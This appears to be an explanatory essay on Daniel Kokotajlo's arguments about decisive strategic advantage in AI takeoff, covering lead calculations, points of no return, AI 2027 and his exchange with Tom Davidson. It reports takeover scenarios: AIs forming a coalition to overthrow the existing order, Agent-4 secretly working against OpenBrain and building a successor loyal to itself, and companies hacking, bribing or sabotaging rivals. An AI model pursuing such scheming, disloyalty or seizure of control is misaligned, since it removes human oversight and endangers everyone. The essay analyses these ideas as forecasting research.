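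One possible answer to this problem was that research might be very unevenly distributed. Kokotajlo thought that if a single corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the beginning of a takeoff lasting several years, that would probably be enough for a DSA, but he gave no calculation. The 30% row in the table above doesn't show whether he was right, because it assumes a rival equally good at turning old ideas into new ones, and a corporation with 30% of the world's research might have no such rival.

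Suppose instead that its nearest rival does 10% and that both hoard everything they find. If the world produces 1,000 relevant ideas a year, the corporation's lead grows by 200 a year and takes fifteen years to reach 3,000. If the world produces 10,000 a year, it takes eighteen months. So 30% could be enough near the fast end of the range in Christiano's slogan, but probably not near the slow end, where the takeoff might end before the lead reaches 3,000.

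Kokotajlo also wondered whether he and Christiano had been talking past each other. Christiano had accepted that a major nation could pull far ahead, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a corporation taking over the United States government through lobbying and activism, helped by new technology and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting a war against it. He thought AIs that the corporation had built or bought would usually have taken over the corporation already. This route doesn't obviously require thirty years' worth of progress, but it also means that the calculation about leads is no longer much use for judging how likely a takeover is.

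By 2021 Kokotajlo was thinking less about DSAs and more about points of no return, the moments after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome from AI. Such a moment may come well before any AI can conquer the world. He also now preferred a different definition of slow and fast takeoff, and suggested the old discussion might no longer be very relevant.

The disaster he now found most plausible was a version of one that Christiano had described in *What failure looks like* (2019). In a comment, Kokotajlo described powerful AI systems that decide the time has come to defect, form a coalition and overthrow the existing order, much like the leaders of a coup or a revolution. The coalition could include systems from many projects, so no project would need to be far ahead of the others. He added that he and Christiano might disagree less than he had thought.

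A commenter asked how anyone could predict how capable an AI would need to be to gain a DSA or pass a point of no return. The commenter proposed economic power as an upper limit, since an AI that controlled more than half of the world's output could probably win by direct military force. Kokotajlo preferred to list the skills that might lead to a point of no return if AIs or some faction had enough of them, and then look for a way to measure each skill. He offered no new probability to replace the 30% or more he had given in 2019.

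### The vote

LessWrong's yearly review is meant to check which posts still hold up after the excitement of publication has passed. According to *The LessWrong 2019 Review* (2020), the organizers also wanted to reward good writing, find out what the community thought of the most important posts, and select material for a book. Users who had registered before 2019 could nominate posts from 2019 during the first two weeks of December 2020. Posts with at least two nominations then had about a month of public review, followed by two weeks of voting.

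Each voter had 500 points. The first vote for a post used one point, the second two, the third three, and so on, so five votes for the same post used 15 points. Votes against a post used points at the same rate. This system, a form of quadratic voting, lets people express strong opinions but gives them fewer votes in total if they concentrate their points on a few favorites. The organizers published separate results for all voters and for those with at least 1,000 karma, which users earn when others upvote their writing. They planned to give more weight to the second group when choosing posts for the book.

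Kokotajlo's essay received two nominations, just enough to qualify, and four reviews, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Nominated Posts for the 2019 Review*. His question about three-year leads received only one nomination and did not qualify. One supporter of the essay disagreed with parts of it and did not expect a slow takeoff, but thought Kokotajlo was asking many of the right questions. Another said Kokotajlo had opened a crucial conversation and followed it with many useful posts. Kokotajlo asked whether he could revise the essay if it was chosen.

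One reviewer opposed Kokotajlo's advice to leave the post out of the book. The reviewer argued that the flaw at most changed how long a lead would last and did not invalidate the post's main claim, that a soft takeoff can still lead to a DSA, and considered the correction a reasonable edit to make for the book. Readers had also spent more time on the post's claims and examples than on its uncertain conclusion, and the reviewer saw nothing in the correction that undermined Kokotajlo's 2020 work.

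Kokotajlo agreed that the claim in the title survived. But he thought the core argument now led to "something close to the opposite conclusion", because shrinking leads work more strongly against a DSA when AI progress is distributed more widely among projects, and wide distribution is a large part of what makes a takeoff soft. He said that if he rewrote the essay to say what he now believed, it would be a completely different post, made up mostly of the review he had just published. The reviewer replied that this would be an even better contribution, because it identified a cause that makes a DSA in a slow takeoff different in kind from one in an intelligence explosion.

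The reviewer was right about the title, in which Kokotajlo claims only that a DSA can happen. But the correction changes much more than the timing. In Kokotajlo's example of a 10% in-house share, a tenfold rise in pace cuts a three-year lead to less than five months, when the project still needs three years. Another user found it hard to judge a post that Kokotajlo himself considered superseded, and leaned toward taking him at his word.

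Voting opened on 12 January 2021. Of the 88 people who voted, 61 had at least 1,000 karma. In that group's vote, the essay tied with one other post for 86th place out of more than 100, which the organizers recorded as a rank of 86.5. *What failure looks like* came first.

The ranking does not show why the essay placed so low. Some voters may have followed Kokotajlo's advice, while others may have disliked the argument or preferred other posts.

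## How the argument returned in Kokotajlo's later forecasting

Although Kokotajlo advised LessWrong to leave his 2019 essay out of its book, he later included both the essay and his review of it in *Takeoff and Takeover in the Past and Future*, a sequence of eight of his posts. He recommends three of the other posts to readers short of time. One is his essay on Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso. The other two, which he calls the most important in the sequence, are about points of no return rather than one project's lead.

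### Points of no return

Kokotajlo published *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* in October 2020, partly for people planning careers around forecasts of AI. He argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, because a plan that produces results just before AIs seize political control may be too late. In one of his examples, a developer has a superhuman AI under control, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there isn't time to persuade them of the danger. The outcome would already be fixed at that point, even though the AIs might take years to gain control.

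That example reverses Kokotajlo's 2019 worry, because the danger comes from rivals being close behind. A longer lead would give the first developer time to work on alignment.

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 2020), Kokotajlo applied the idea to Christiano's test of how quickly world output doubles. He argues that AI could push the world past a point of no return before output growth speeds up at all, because the two events require different abilities and take different amounts of time. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might become the power behind a political faction, but to transform the economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to build factories. He cites European expansion as a precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output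 didn't really pick up until around 1850.

One of his scenarios resembles the hoarding he described in 2019. Superpowers in a kind of cold war keep most of the best AI research off the market, so output doesn't accelerate even though the technology exists. In this scenario, however, several powers hoard at once, and none of them has to be ahead.

Kokotajlo proposed judging the speed of takeoff by conditions before the first likely point of no return. He would ask whether smaller AI failures give warning, how much the AIs differ from one another, how worried people are, how strange the world has become, and how widely AI progress is spread among projects. The last of these is what remains of the DSA question. Kokotajlo later wrote that he still stood by the post. Christiano had said to Kokotajlo that he still expected output to accelerate first, because companies would develop AI products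 much faster than they developed earlier technologies.

### The lead in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. They say they drew on trend extrapolations, wargames, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. They also mention Kokotajlo's August 2021 scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, which was the last post in his sequence. *AI 2027* shares several features with the 2019 essay, including a secretive leader, spies and a lead of a few months, but these similarities don't establish that the authors built on the essay.

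OpenBrain's competitors start three to nine months behind. AI 2027 uses a multiplier to measure how much AI speeds up OpenBrain's research. At 1.5x, a week of work with AI produces as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's multiplier | Position of DeepCent, the leading Chinese project |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | about 1.5x | About six months behind |
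| January 2027 | 3x | Spies know about OpenBrain's unreleased model, Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | 4x | Has had a stolen copy of Agent-2 since February |
| June 2027 | 10x | One spy still passes on OpenBrain's methods |
| August 2027 | 25x | Two months behind, with a multiplier of 10x |
| September 2027 | 50x | Still two months behind |

The theft takes less than two hours, but DeepCent still can't keep pace. By August OpenBrain has 20% of the world's computing power for AI and DeepCent has 10%, which the authors give as the main reason DeepCent progresses only half as fast. Secrecy also improves as the stakes rise. The government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches the last Chinese spy.

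In August DeepCent's multiplier is 10x, the same as OpenBrain's in June. OpenBrain's lead is therefore the progress it has made in those two months at between 10x and 25x, or roughly two to four years of progress at the ordinary pace. Its six-month lead in mid-2026 was worth only about nine months at that pace. The lead is now much shorter in calendar time but represents more progress, as Kokotajlo's corrected model would predict, although in the story much of the shortening is due to theft. The multiplier also overstates overall progress because it leaves out computing power. In June, algorithms improve ten times faster than usual, but AI as a whole improves only about five times faster.

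In October 2027 a committee of company and government representatives has to decide what to do about OpenBrain's newest AI, Agent-4, which seems to be working against the company. DeepCent is two months behind, and those who want to keep using Agent-4 argue that stopping would give up the lead. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it, Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, and AIs eventually take control from both the United States and China. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain stops using Agent-4 and builds systems that people can understand better. The government gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American rivals so that it can be cautious without losing its lead, and OpenBrain's AI later bargains with China's from a stronger position.

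Alexander used Bostrom's term directly in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He compared superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every intellectual task, to nuclear weapons when only one country had them. If a rival will have the weapon next year, the country that has it now must use its advantage or lose it. This also resembles the 2019 essay, and the resemblance doesn't depend on the thirty-year threshold.

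### Could one country outgrow the world?

The argument's return is documented in August 2025 comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson. Davidson studies the economic effects of advanced AI at Forethought, a research organization. He asked whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth, without attacking anybody.

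Today a country that grows has to wait for more workers. Once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, it can use its output to build more of them, and they produce more output in turn. Growth then gets faster and faster. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k is a constant. A bigger country grows faster under this equation, but two countries still follow the same curve, with the smaller one a fixed number of years behind.

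In a footnote, Davidson considers two countries whose outputs differ by 50%. At today's growth of 3% a year, the larger is about 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, the same 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the larger economy is 2⁷, or 128, times the size of the other and produces more than 99% of their combined output. The two countries are like the identical cars in Kokotajlo's 2021 review. This result holds only if each country develops entirely on its own.

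Davidson then considers trade. Countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, so a country with a quarter of world output can't outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries trade among themselves. It would need more than half of world output to do that. He thinks the United States might reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and a similar increase would take the American share from about 25% to about 72%.

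Davidson finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Countries behind the frontier can copy, as Japan and China did when they grew quickly in the twentieth century. He points out that OpenAI made models like o1 much easier to reproduce when it announced o1 with a graph of how performance improved with more computing at the time of use. He also expects American AI companies to compete to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. For example, AIs would show German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories, and the technology would spread with the sales. He tentatively concluded that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion.

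### The exchange with Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo disagreed about how much effort this would take. He linked to the "Leaks & Spies" section of his 2019 essay, which contains Claim 3, and said that people leak, spy and copy "at ordinary human pace". If China were progressing at 100 times the normal speed, American engineers would still need about as long as usual to take apart a Chinese product and work out how to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. He added that spying would become harder once AIs did the research, because few or no people would know the secrets.

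Davidson asked why AI would speed up invention but not copying, which is easier because the copier starts with clues. Kokotajlo had been assuming that only the leader had superintelligence, while Davidson had been assuming that China was six months behind and that Europeans could use both Chinese and American AI. Kokotajlo agreed that if other countries had equally good AI, copying might speed up almost as much as invention.

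But he thought a gap of six months would leave the follower's AI far behind. At the speeds in *AI 2027*, when the leader's algorithms are improving 100 times faster than normal, a project six months behind doesn't yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson found this fairly persuasive and estimated that the gap might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast.

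Kokotajlo later returned to his military argument of 2019. He wrote that over the last century, a lead of 20 years, or 40 if 20 seemed too short, was arguably enough for a country as small as Israel to beat one as large as the United States. A six-month lead at 100 times the normal pace would correspond to 50 years. His first example gave Israel 5% of the world's computing power for AI and the United States more than ten times as much, but he withdrew it because the United States would catch up quickly. In his new example, Israel already had superintelligence and the United States needed another six months to reach it, which he admitted was unlikely.

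Davidson's remaining doubts were mostly about physical production. AI companies depend on ASML, a Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the machines that make the most advanced chips. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the second-best AI company. Kokotajlo answered that the leading AI company could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or pay its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson replied that ASML keeps important knowledge offline and in people's heads, and that the leader would lose many months even with the suppliers' help. He thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that the leader might sabotage its rivals for years, which would leave ASML with no other AI company to wait for.

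Kokotajlo and Davidson moved closer but still disagreed about whether a single company could outgrow everyone else. Kokotajlo thought it might be able to. Davidson thought it probably could not, for economic reasons, but called the idea more plausible than he had before. In the case he considered most realistic, a company with a six-month lead has about $250 billion of physical capital that can double every month. Six doublings would give it $16 trillion, while the rest of the world has roughly $400 trillion. To outgrow the rest of the world, the company would therefore need its doublings to become much faster, which Davidson thought possible, or it would need to keep its lead for longer.

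### The 2021 correction applied to the 2025 argument

The 2021 review did not reject Claim 3, so Kokotajlo could reasonably use it again. But his figure of 50 years repeats the mistake that the review corrected, because a project that is six months ahead today won't necessarily still be six months ahead when progress is 100 times faster.

If a project starts with a six-month lead at the normal pace and the pace then rises by a factor of 100, its clock-time lead in the corrected model is 6 × 100^(f−1) months, where f is its in-house share.

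| In-house share | Clock-time lead at 100x | Worth at the normal pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 50 years |
| 90% | 3.8 months | 32 years |
| 80% | 2.4 months | 20 years |
| 50% | 18 days | 5 years |
| 10% | 3 days | 9.5 months |

The project needs an in-house share of about 89% to reach the 30-year threshold from 2019, and about 80% to reach the 20 years Kokotajlo mentioned in 2025. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier one for a tenfold rise in pace.

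Such shares are far above the 10% in Kokotajlo's 2021 example, but AIs that do research could raise the leader's share. Suppose the leader gains 100 ideas a year, 90 of them from public research, and then speeds up to 10,000 a year. If public research still yields 90, the leader finds 99% of its new ideas itself. If public research has grown by the same factor, the leader's share is still 10%. The revived argument is therefore much stronger for a project whose own AIs do nearly all the relevant research than for one that benefits from a worldwide boom.

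Davidson's objections matter here because the in-house share counts only ideas that the leader keeps. When a German manufacturer copies a robot, or ASML learns something from working with the leader's AI, the idea stops being exclusive. Claim 3 helps the leader with such losses if the copiers are human, but much less if they have their own AI.

Even 50 years might not be enough, because the Israel of 2015 would have faced about 30,000 American nuclear warheads in 1965. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either country because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this. He suggested that a large enough lead in technology might eventually remove a rival's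 ability to strike back, though he called this speculative.

### Leads and policy in 2026

According to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, which gives it a lead of about seven months in model capabilities. If that lead lasted while progress accelerated to about 51 times the normal pace, it would equal about thirty years of normal progress. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers stay close by evading export controls and by distillation, and that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by preventing both. Anthropic competes with those developers, but its argument fits the corrected model, in which copying shortens a lead. A national lead also differs from one company's lead, because the company's nearest competitors may be in the same city.

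Kokotajlo now recommends delaying superintelligence. An episode description in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* presents his *AI 2040: Plan A* as a policy path for doing so, and lists Davidson's feedback among the subjects he discusses. In the corrected model, slower progress alone would not change the number of ideas the leader hoards, and its rivals would take longer to catch up. Rules requiring companies to disclose their methods would reduce the lead, because hoarded ideas would become public.
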